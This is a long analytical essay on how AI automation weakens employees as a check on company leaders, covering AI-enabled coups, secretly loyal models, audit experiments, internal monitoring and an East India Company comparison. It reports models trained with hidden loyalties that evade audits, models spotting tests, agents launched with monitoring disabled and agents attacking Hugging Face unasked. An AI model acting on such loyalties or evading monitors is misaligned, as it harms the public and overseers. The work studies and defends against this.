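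## Employees as a check, and what automation does to it

A chief executive who keeps an order out of the official record still has to give it to somebody. An engineer who receives it can refuse, resign, protest with her colleagues or tell an outsider. Leaders who depend on scarce skills have to consider these responses even when their board is compliant, but they will have less need to as AI systems take over the engineers' work.

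### What employees can do

An employee can refuse an order on her own. She risks her job, because most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason. California, however, protects people who refuse to take part in something illegal. Her refusal works if she is hard to replace and understands what the work is for. Leaders can hide the purpose by dividing a project into harmless-looking pieces. An engineer who builds a tool to search staff messages for leaked passwords may not know that someone will use it to find the chief executive's critics.

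An employee who resigns loses her salary and any stock she has not worked long enough to keep. Her resignation hurts the company if she takes rare knowledge with her or if others leave too, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. A single resignation may help a leader, since the people who stay are probably less likely to object.

Protesting as a group is safer for each employee than protesting alone, because a company cannot easily fire a thousand engineers. But the first people to sign don't know how many will follow. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The staff had stopped one contract but had not gained a lasting say over later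 ones.

Reporting to a regulator or a journalist can work even if no colleague agrees. It carries the greatest legal risk, because the employee may breach a confidentiality agreement, and it achieves little unless the outsider understands the report and can act on it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, keeping the right to criticise OpenAI after leaving could cost an employee a lot of money. In May of that year the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

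Within days of the report, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. Publicity changed the terms quickly, but only after someone had risked a large sum of money to disclose them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as The Hill reports. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, to support an anonymous way of alerting regulators and the public, to allow open criticism and to drop non-disparagement agreements, according to Engadget.

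### The letter and a resignation in 2026

Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder notes that they disagreed among themselves.

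According to Fortune (2026), the letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim, saying in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it believed the world would at some point need to pace AI progress. The letter is good evidence that many staff were worried. But because the leaders supported its aim, it is almost no evidence that staff can restrain them, and Project Maven was a better test of that.

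Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have worked for companies whose chief executives had not signed, and others may have wanted to avoid attention. But if nearly a quarter of the signatories hid their names when senior leaders agreed with them, more would probably do so when their leaders disagreed.

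The letter's effects are hard to separate from those of the summer's hacking incidents. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He and Amodei both called for slower progress in September. Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, although he later signed the voluntary White House accord. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objects that the signatories' demand for "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. The vagueness probably attracted signatures, but it also lets leaders decide what would satisfy the request.

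Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he took a financial loss that most critics avoid. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure drove a surge of public anxiety. Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, but he had signed the July letter and may have been planning the essay already. Coxon's resignation attracted attention because people still expect researchers to understand their company's work better than outsiders do, but it didn't give anyone a vote on what Anthropic did next.

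### What whistleblower laws protect

Employees who report to the authorities have some legal protection, but it depends heavily on what they report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes whistleblower rules. The EU's AI Act extends the general Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

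| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom, outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general or a federal authority |
| EU rules | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and of certain other EU laws | The authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |
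| Proposed US act | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, and security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology | Federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law also bars contracts that prevent protected reports and requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

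Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, SB 53 sets its threshold far too high to cover a chief executive who uses an internal AI system to find his critics. California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected breaches of any law, might still protect an engineer who reported him, as might the EU directive if the executive had broken data protection rules. The proposed federal act would cover a plot to seize control of the government, because that is both a crime and a danger to national security.

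None of the three would clearly protect someone who revealed a lawful plan to entrench the ruling group. For example, a chief executive can legally use the company's best model to work out how to replace independent-minded directors with friends. An engineer who overheard the plan could tell the directors, but SB 53 would not protect her from dismissal if she told a journalist.

Better laws would still do little for a project that hardly any humans work on.

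### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed public account of this change at any company. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to build a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

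Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI did at least large parts of it under close direction. No measured area was fully autonomous.

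Anthropic reported all these figures about itself and used its own models to make the ratings, but an outside check supports the general trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers still controlled the process, mostly using AI as an assistant.

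Readers cannot fully check METR's findings either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could give rivals "a roadmap" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redaction means that Anthropic decides how much outsiders learn about its need for staff.

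The most striking figure, which is also the most weakly supported, comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) found that another staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

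### Who drops out first

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report from Apollo Research, distinguishes between automating work, automating the review of that work, and automating decisions about what to do. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that companies have nearly finished automating the work and are rapidly automating its review. Senior people still make the most important decisions.

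People now review very little of what AI systems do. OpenAI's disclosures imply that people examine between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the weekly total is 50 to 100 million transcripts, so people read at most one in a million.

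Replacing employees with agents while senior people still make the decisions increases the risk of power concentration, because it removes the people who might refuse to carry out orders. Senior people's continued control is reassuring if the main danger is losing control to the agents, as Pistillo and colleagues fear. Automated monitors are a poor substitute for employees who might refuse, because the monitors, like outside evaluators, could miss misuse carried out by an obedient agent.

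People who remain in the process may also lose the habit of independent judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. An engineer who approves work based on an agent's summary could miss something that she would have refused to build herself. The report proposes testing this by planting flawed proposals and counting how often people reject them. The same test would work for improper orders, although a company's leaders are unlikely to run it voluntarily.

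### From 200 researchers to ten

Suppose a leader wants to give the company's models a secret loyalty to himself. The project once needed 200 researchers who understood its purpose, and now needs ten. Each researcher has the same probability *p* of objecting, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. The chance that at least one of *n* researchers objects is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 200 researchers independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 87%. With ten researchers, it is just under 10%.

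| Chance that each researcher objects | At least one of 200 objects | At least one of 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 1% |
| 1% | 87% | 10% |
| 5% | More than 99.9% | 40% |

Automation reduces the chance of a joint protest even more. A leader can dismiss one objector as a crank, but three can confirm one another's accounts. If each person has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least three object falls from about 32% to about 0.01%.

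Colleagues influence one another, so assuming independence overstates the chance that someone on a large team will object. Suppose that half of all such projects have a cover story so convincing that nobody objects, and that in the other half each researcher has a 2% chance of objecting. Each researcher's average chance of objecting is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 200 objects falls to 49%. For the team of ten, the figure barely changes, at 9%. A company whose staff already think alike therefore has less of this protection to begin with, and automation removes less of it.

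A leader could also choose the ten most loyal people. If that reduced each one's chance of objecting to 0.1%, the chance that anybody speaks up would be only 1%. People in a small team might feel more responsible for objecting, because they cannot assume that a colleague will speak first. But to restore the original 87% chance that somebody objects, each of the ten would need to be about 18 times as likely to object as each of the original 200 was, and a stronger sense of responsibility would hardly make that much difference.

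Anthropic's index does not show that teams have shrunk like this, because it measures shares of work rather than numbers of people. A company may hire more researchers if each one becomes more productive. But a growing company can still run very small projects. If ten people and several thousand agents can do what once took 200 people, a leader can choose which ten know about the project, even if the company has thousands of other employees.

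### Shared interests, scarce skills and AI that refuses

Employees may never have been much of a check, because many own stock and want what the leaders want. An engineer might hold $10 million in shares and think that exposing a project has a one in five chance of halving the company's value. She would lose $1 million on average by speaking up, and would also risk her job. OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares when they demanded Altman's return in 2023. If money keeps most people quiet, the upper rows of the table are the realistic ones, and automation weakens a check that was already weak. But Coxon gave up his unvested equity, and it takes only one such person to make a report to the authorities.

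Automation could also give the few remaining employees more leverage. An employee who refuses to work takes away 0.5% of a team of 200 but 10% of a team of ten, and each of those ten may be directing hundreds of agents. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An engineer who stops responding could therefore delay a lot of work.

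A remaining researcher's advantage would last only while the leader could not replace her. As with a dictator's winning coalition, her leverage depends on how many outsiders could take her place as well as how few insiders remain. Having to wait for her gives her leverage, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to remove her, because human steps take up a larger share of development time as the other steps speed up. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without people in 2027 or 2028. Companies have missed such targets before, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The remaining researchers may have a few years of unusual influence, and would do better to use it to obtain lasting protections than to win individual disputes.

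AI systems might take over employees' role as a check by refusing improper orders or reporting them. But if the 30,000 or so agents at work inside Anthropic were all copies of one model, they would share the same training, so a prompt that persuaded one copy would probably persuade most of the others. This uniformity would help if the model refused reliably, because a leader could not get around one copy's refusal by asking another. However, the company trains the model and can retrain it, while human employees bring consciences that the company did not give them.

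## AI systems that answer to company leaders

Because a company can retrain its models, the people who control the training decide what the models will refuse to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine where this could lead in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

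Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI systems that outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They identify three risk factors: leaders could have an AI workforce that openly obeys them, AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

### A workforce that openly obeys its leaders

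A company's managers could create an obedient workforce without breaking any law. Forethought imagines a company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management convinces the company that these would slow the work. The system will then carry out unethical orders if they are legal. These could include an order to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to someone, which Forethought thinks might not be illegal.

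A chief executive has the most to gain from an AI system that answers to company leaders, but a head of research who only wanted faster results could create the same system. It would replace the engineers who might have refused an improper order.

Open obedience is the easiest of the three risks to detect, because anyone who can use the model can test for it. An auditor could give the model the same improper order twice, once as a junior engineer and once as the chief executive, and compare the answers. The auditor would need access to the version that staff use, which may be a "helpful-only" model.

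### What the published rules ask of models

Forethought recommends putting limits into model specs, the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave and that it uses to train them. Anthropic's model spec, which it calls a constitution, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It adds, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, describes this encouragement of conscientious objection as the most striking part of the constitution.

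OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between the instructions a model receives. It also contains "red-line principles", OpenAI's own commitments on human safety and human rights. In one, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (the standing instructions a company gives a model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The model does not enforce this promise by refusing such instructions, so users have to trust OpenAI to keep it.

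OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same reasoning would count against asking a model to judge whether OpenAI's leaders were using their power legitimately.

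Each approach has a weakness when the company's leaders are the problem. A model that judges legitimacy can refuse the chief executive, but the executive can mislead it, for example by describing a plan to fill the board with friends as routine succession planning. It is also unclear whether "illegitimate" covers entrenchment by lawful means. A model that relies more on a ranking of whose instructions take priority is more predictable, but it protects users less if the people at the top of the ranking misbehave.

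The more serious weakness is that each company can rewrite its own text. Anyone may copy *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), but only Anthropic can train Claude on a new version. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly. He also points out that Anthropic has not said who is in charge of the text. An article in Lawfare also asks what authority gives the document constitutional status.

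A national constitution restrains leaders partly because they cannot amend it alone. But a chief executive who wanted an obedient Claude could have Claude's constitution changed, or use a model that Anthropic had never trained on it. Publishing the constitution gives some protection, because readers would probably notice within days if Anthropic deleted the sentence about requests from Anthropic. They would not notice an internal model trained on different rules.

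A company could keep most of the document easy to amend and protect only this passage. Anthropic could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before weakening it, and OpenAI could give the Foundation's safety committee a similar veto. Both bodies would also need a way to check which rules the internal models had learned.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model serves a person or group that researchers call its principal. Forethought thinks the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI project, although it could also be a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary. At present, secretly changing a prominent model would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did the research, a chief executive could have them do this work too, without human conspirators who might reveal the plan. One secretly loyal generation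 could then help to build the next, until such systems reached the government and the armed forces.

Standard descriptions of insider threats do not fit a chief executive well. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes insiders as highly skilled technically, but limited to their own access and expertise and deterred by criminal prosecution. That description fits an engineer with a grievance, but a chief executive could authorise his own access and use AI for any expertise he lacked, and the threat of prosecution would do little to deter him if his actions were legal.

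Secret loyalties vary widely in how much harm they could do. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues that classifies them by when the model acts and what it then does. They range from a fixed action triggered by a fixed cue to a model constantly judging for itself when and how to help its principal. A loyalty that only makes a model praise a politician on cue won't lead it to plan a coup. A broad loyalty is far more dangerous, but it affects behaviour in more situations and so gives auditors more chances to notice it.

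The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that three conditions must hold at once for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. One is that the principal can train the model to be loyal.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) reports that one deployed frontier model consistently consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weak evidence of a secret loyalty, because people noticed the behaviour and it may have been unintended. But it shows that a company can release a model that gives one person's opinions special weight.

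A witness could reveal a secret loyalty, and records of who changed the training data and code could too. Without either, auditors would have to find it by examining the model.

### How well auditors find hidden objectives

Researchers study such audits by giving a model a hidden objective and asking somebody else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams succeeded. People cannot play again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead.

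Researchers made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained it not to admit the behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

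The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue. Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. The investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% with the easiest group of targets and 22.2% with the hardest.

Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The investigator also made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, it never used that tool.

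Real audits could be harder. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find, and could not offer ten guesses about whom a model secretly served. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted through narrow extra training, like theirs, may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop more gradually. But the investigator, Haiku, is a small model, and a more capable one might do much better.

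In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of test conversations. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. Auditors without access to the models' internals then tried five prompting techniques, 30 times each on every model.

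| What the auditors knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The above, plus what triggers the loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| The above, plus the politician's identity but not the trigger | 21 of 450 |

The auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the models were loyal to, and even then they succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. An automated auditing agent also failed to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones when it was not given the politician's identity. When given both the identity and the trigger, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations under the same test, so such answers did not prove that a model was loyal.

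Lamerton and Roger suggest testing many combinations of principal and trigger and comparing the results, but warn that the number of conversations needed rises quickly. At 20 conversations per combination, checking 10,000 possible principals against 50 triggers would take ten million conversations. A government checking one company's models could start with ten founders and executives. Testing them against 50 triggers would take only 10,000 conversations, but the search would fail if nobody had thought of the right trigger.

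Checking the training data worked better. When one in eight examples was part of the tampering, so were five of the seven that an AI monitor rated most suspicious. When one in 32 was, the monitor gave three examples its highest rating, and one of them was part of the tampering. These numbers are small, but a single find could be enough to start an investigation. An auditor who sees only the finished model may therefore miss the most useful evidence. Lamerton and Roger caution that more sophisticated tampering might escape this check too.

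Lamerton and Roger's experiment cannot show how a frontier company's models would perform, because the models they used were small, the loyalty was narrow, and they did not test methods that look inside a model. A company with far more resources could hide a loyalty better, though auditors with full access could also search for it more effectively.

Evidence from production models gives little reason for confidence that current tests can detect misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. A writer for Redwood Research is unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model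 about a year from now.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made its test environment realistic enough that models could not reliably distinguish it from real use. But when researchers asked them to, the models could still identify alignment tests by the tasks in them. A secretly loyal model with that ability might behave well only while it was being audited.

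None of these production cases involved loyalty to a person. But if auditors miss accidental faults, they will probably find it even harder to detect one that a chief executive has hidden using the company's best system.

### Exclusive access and Claude Mythos

Forethought expects fewer projects at the frontier and fewer people within each project able to use its best systems. A chief executive could demand to use them unmonitored, citing productivity or legal risk. A head of security could cut off most of the staff out of a genuine fear of theft. The few people left with access could then use AI instead of recruiting strategists, lawyers or hackers, who might refuse to help them. The headcounts that Charnock and colleagues propose would show the change, as would records of who receives the company's computing power.

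The closest real case is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos in spring 2026. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly, so it limited access to its staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, which were to use the model to secure important systems. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

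Giving selected partners access to the model was a sensible way to give defenders a head start over attackers. It also let many people outside Anthropic use the model and learn what it could do. But Anthropic used its own criteria to decide who deserved protection first, and two of the partners belonged to groups that had invested in Anthropic. A government or company without access had to hope that somebody else would find the flaws in its systems.

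By September OpenAI had its own Critical-level model, Astra, which ended Anthropic's advantage. Competition had increased the number of companies with such capabilities from one to at least two, but it had not given the public access to them, because Astra's public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

### From control of a company to control of a state

Company leaders who wanted to seize a state would need five things to be true:

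- AI systems can do the necessary work.
- Few people need to cooperate.
- The company's lead is large enough.
- Others notice too late.
- The group can make its gain permanent.

The five premises are not independent. AI that can do the work also reduces the number of people needed, and it may lengthen the lead by speeding up research. Someone who thinks the first premise is likely should therefore give the whole route a higher chance than the product of the five probabilities, which is about 3% if each is 50%.

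AI systems such as Mythos can already do some of the necessary hacking, and OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The other capabilities are further away. Forethought's main scenarios involve robots that fully replace soldiers, or factories that build weapons without human workers, and no army has handed its fighting over to robots. Forethought argues that automated research could make all these capabilities appear at around the same time, so robot armies may arrive with little warning.

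The biggest obstacle to a chief executive seizing power is currently his need for other people's cooperation. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out, but a chief executive commands none. To get military force, he would need the armed forces to depend on systems that were secretly loyal to him or that he could hack, or he would have to build weapons in secret. Automation is reducing the number of employees who could refuse to help him, but it has done much less to replace the soldiers, judges and civil servants who could refuse to obey him after he took power.

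Public rankings suggest that no company has a long lead. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year, so a three-point lead equals only about 11 weeks of progress.

On 7 September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on a separate index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its new model, which it said was ahead of other leading open models. Anyone can download open models, and no company can take them back. A leader's opponents could use them against him, but they would be less capable than the leader's own systems.

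These rankings mostly compare released models, so they could miss a long lead inside one company. If a company with a three-month lead improved 1.9 times as fast as its closest rival, to use METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration, it would be almost 14 months ahead after a year. Rivals also use AI in their research, so the real gap would probably grow more slowly. But Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company as expecting an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

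Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough. A few weeks might be enough to exploit a flaw that many military systems shared, but building a private army would surely take longer.

Outsiders are likely to notice an attack that has a victim. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A secret loyalty has no obvious victim, so it could go unnoticed for much longer.

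Noticing a problem also helps only if someone acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and human review began three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. The reviewers had no reason to protect the agent. If it had been following a chief executive's orders, they might have let it keep running.

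The evidence that this power would be permanent is the weakest. Forethought argues that new rulers could replace even their closest allies with AI and use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. But the systems' loyalty would have to carry over to each new generation. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each replacement, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten. A ruler could stop replacing the systems, but would then risk falling behind foreign rivals.

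AI companies also cannot yet guarantee that their models will pursue the goals they are given, even when the companies train them openly. A chief executive who relied on such systems to seize power could lose that power to them. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but it would not help the people the executive had overthrown.

### Logs, approvals, audits and shared access

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks the safeguards are worthwhile, partly because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders would also have a harder time finding an excuse to remove safeguards that barely reduce productivity.

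Logging internal use is the easiest place to start. Forethought wants companies to review patterns across many sessions, together with the user's role, because a single request for legal research or a list of software flaws can look innocent. Human reviewers currently see almost none of what internal agents do, but they could prioritise sessions run by the people with the most power. If 12 executives each ran 100 sessions a week, reviewers would have 1,200 to read. That is 24 times as many as people at Anthropic now review, but a small team could still manage it.

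The logs must cover everyone in the company, since a chief executive could probably give his orders through an assistant. He could probably also disable monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to disable its own monitoring. An outside body could test these reviewers with planted orders, much as the US Transportation Security Administration adds fictitious weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray images.

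Automation reduces the number of conspirators a leader needs, and requiring several people's approval would directly restore some of that need. Forethought suggests requiring it for access to models without safeguards, and wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. Who appoints the approvers matters more than how many there are. If three approvers each had an independent 20% chance of refusing an improper order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 49%. If the chief executive chose three loyal people with a 2% chance each, it would be only 6%.

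Companies can also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Keeping copies of the fingerprint in several places would expose later tampering, but would not reveal a loyalty already there when the company took the fingerprint.

Independent audits need to start early. If an army audits a model only when buying it, the audit may come too late, since disloyal systems inside the company could already have prepared the model for it. Auditors should therefore check internal models before those models help build their successors. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, the training data, and the code with its full history of changes. The experiments suggest that the training data would be especially useful.

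Companies do not yet give auditors dependable access. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety dropped out of scope partway through METR's assessment of Anthropic. An auditor looking for a secret project would need that kind of figure, because unexplained use of computing power could be the first sign of one.

Sharing access addresses the danger of one group having capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought would give the public most tools for planning and strategy, give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and give AI research tools to staff and auditors. Several government bodies would oversee military tools. Dividing access this way limits the risk from terrorists and hostile states, but somebody still has to choose the recipients, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

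Giving people access to AI also does not give them control over it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*, Altman claims that power over superintelligence will either concentrate in a few companies or spread among the people, and that OpenAI wants the second outcome. The article notes that he emphasises users' access to the technology and does not present competition between many providers as an alternative. Millions of people could use ChatGPT every day without being able to stop OpenAI from keeping a better model for its leaders.

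A chief executive would find it hardest to remove safeguards that the company's customers control. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that systems secretly loyal to one company's leaders could not carry out a coup alone. The suppliers would have to avoid using the same company's AI to design their systems, because that company could then compromise all of them.

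## How control by company leaders differs from control by a state

Governments can guard against a disloyal AI company by buying from several suppliers, but officials can abuse AI too. A small group could gain control through AI in three situations: company leaders could hold power through ownership and technology, officials could use AI to seize the state or stay in office unlawfully, or a government could take over an AI company.

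| | Company leaders in control | Officials who seize or keep the state | Government that takes over a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Votes, contracts and possession of the models | Public office, used beyond its legal limits | A statute, a contract or force |
| Means of coercion | Dismissal, or refusal to supply | Police, army, prosecution and taxes | The state's usual powers, plus the company's models |
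| Who can remove them | Directors or shareholders, unless the leaders control both | Voters, legislature and courts while these still work; otherwise rivals or the army | Voters and legislature, by replacing the officials |
| Whether people can leave | Staff and most customers can | Citizens must emigrate, if the borders are open | Staff can resign; citizens must emigrate |
| What the public can see | Products and company filings, but little internal use | Whatever the rulers allow | Budgets and hearings, but few classified details |
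| How it ends | Sale, break-up, bankruptcy, a sunset clause or the founder's death | Election, revolt, another coup or the ruler's death | Repeal, sale or return to private owners |

A chief executive can dismiss people and cut off customers but cannot arrest anyone. An engineer who dislikes Anthropic's leaders can join OpenAI, but citizens have to obey their government or emigrate.

Company leaders can nevertheless be harder to remove than elected officials. The US Constitution bars anyone from winning more than two presidential elections, while the founders of Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic have no term limit. But officials can sometimes remove their own term limits. In 2018 China's legislature entrenched Xi Jinping in the strict sense by abolishing the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed him to stay on.

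Forethought describes two ways a head of state could build up personal control without owning an AI company. In one, an army responds to a crisis by replacing soldiers with robots that it trains to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In the other, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him proceed.

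### The East India Company

The East India Company shows how a business can acquire the powers of a state, and how slowly a legislature may take them back. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It hired soldiers to guard its trading posts, then used them to intervene in Indian politics. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. These taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. By the early nineteenth century the company had an army of about 200,000.

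From 1767 the East India Company paid the British government £400,000 a year, so ministers had a financial interest in its conquests. By 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan, which gave Parliament its first good opportunity to impose conditions.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent £1.4 million, appointed a governor-general and council, and required directors to show ministers their letters from India | Its trade, army and territory |
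| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct government, revenue and war | Its trade, most appointments and the right to recall a governor-general |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India | Its monopolies on tea and trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether | The administration of India and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1853 | Let the Crown appoint six of its 18 directors | The administration, until Parliament decided otherwise |
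| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | Its dividend, until it dissolved in 1874 |

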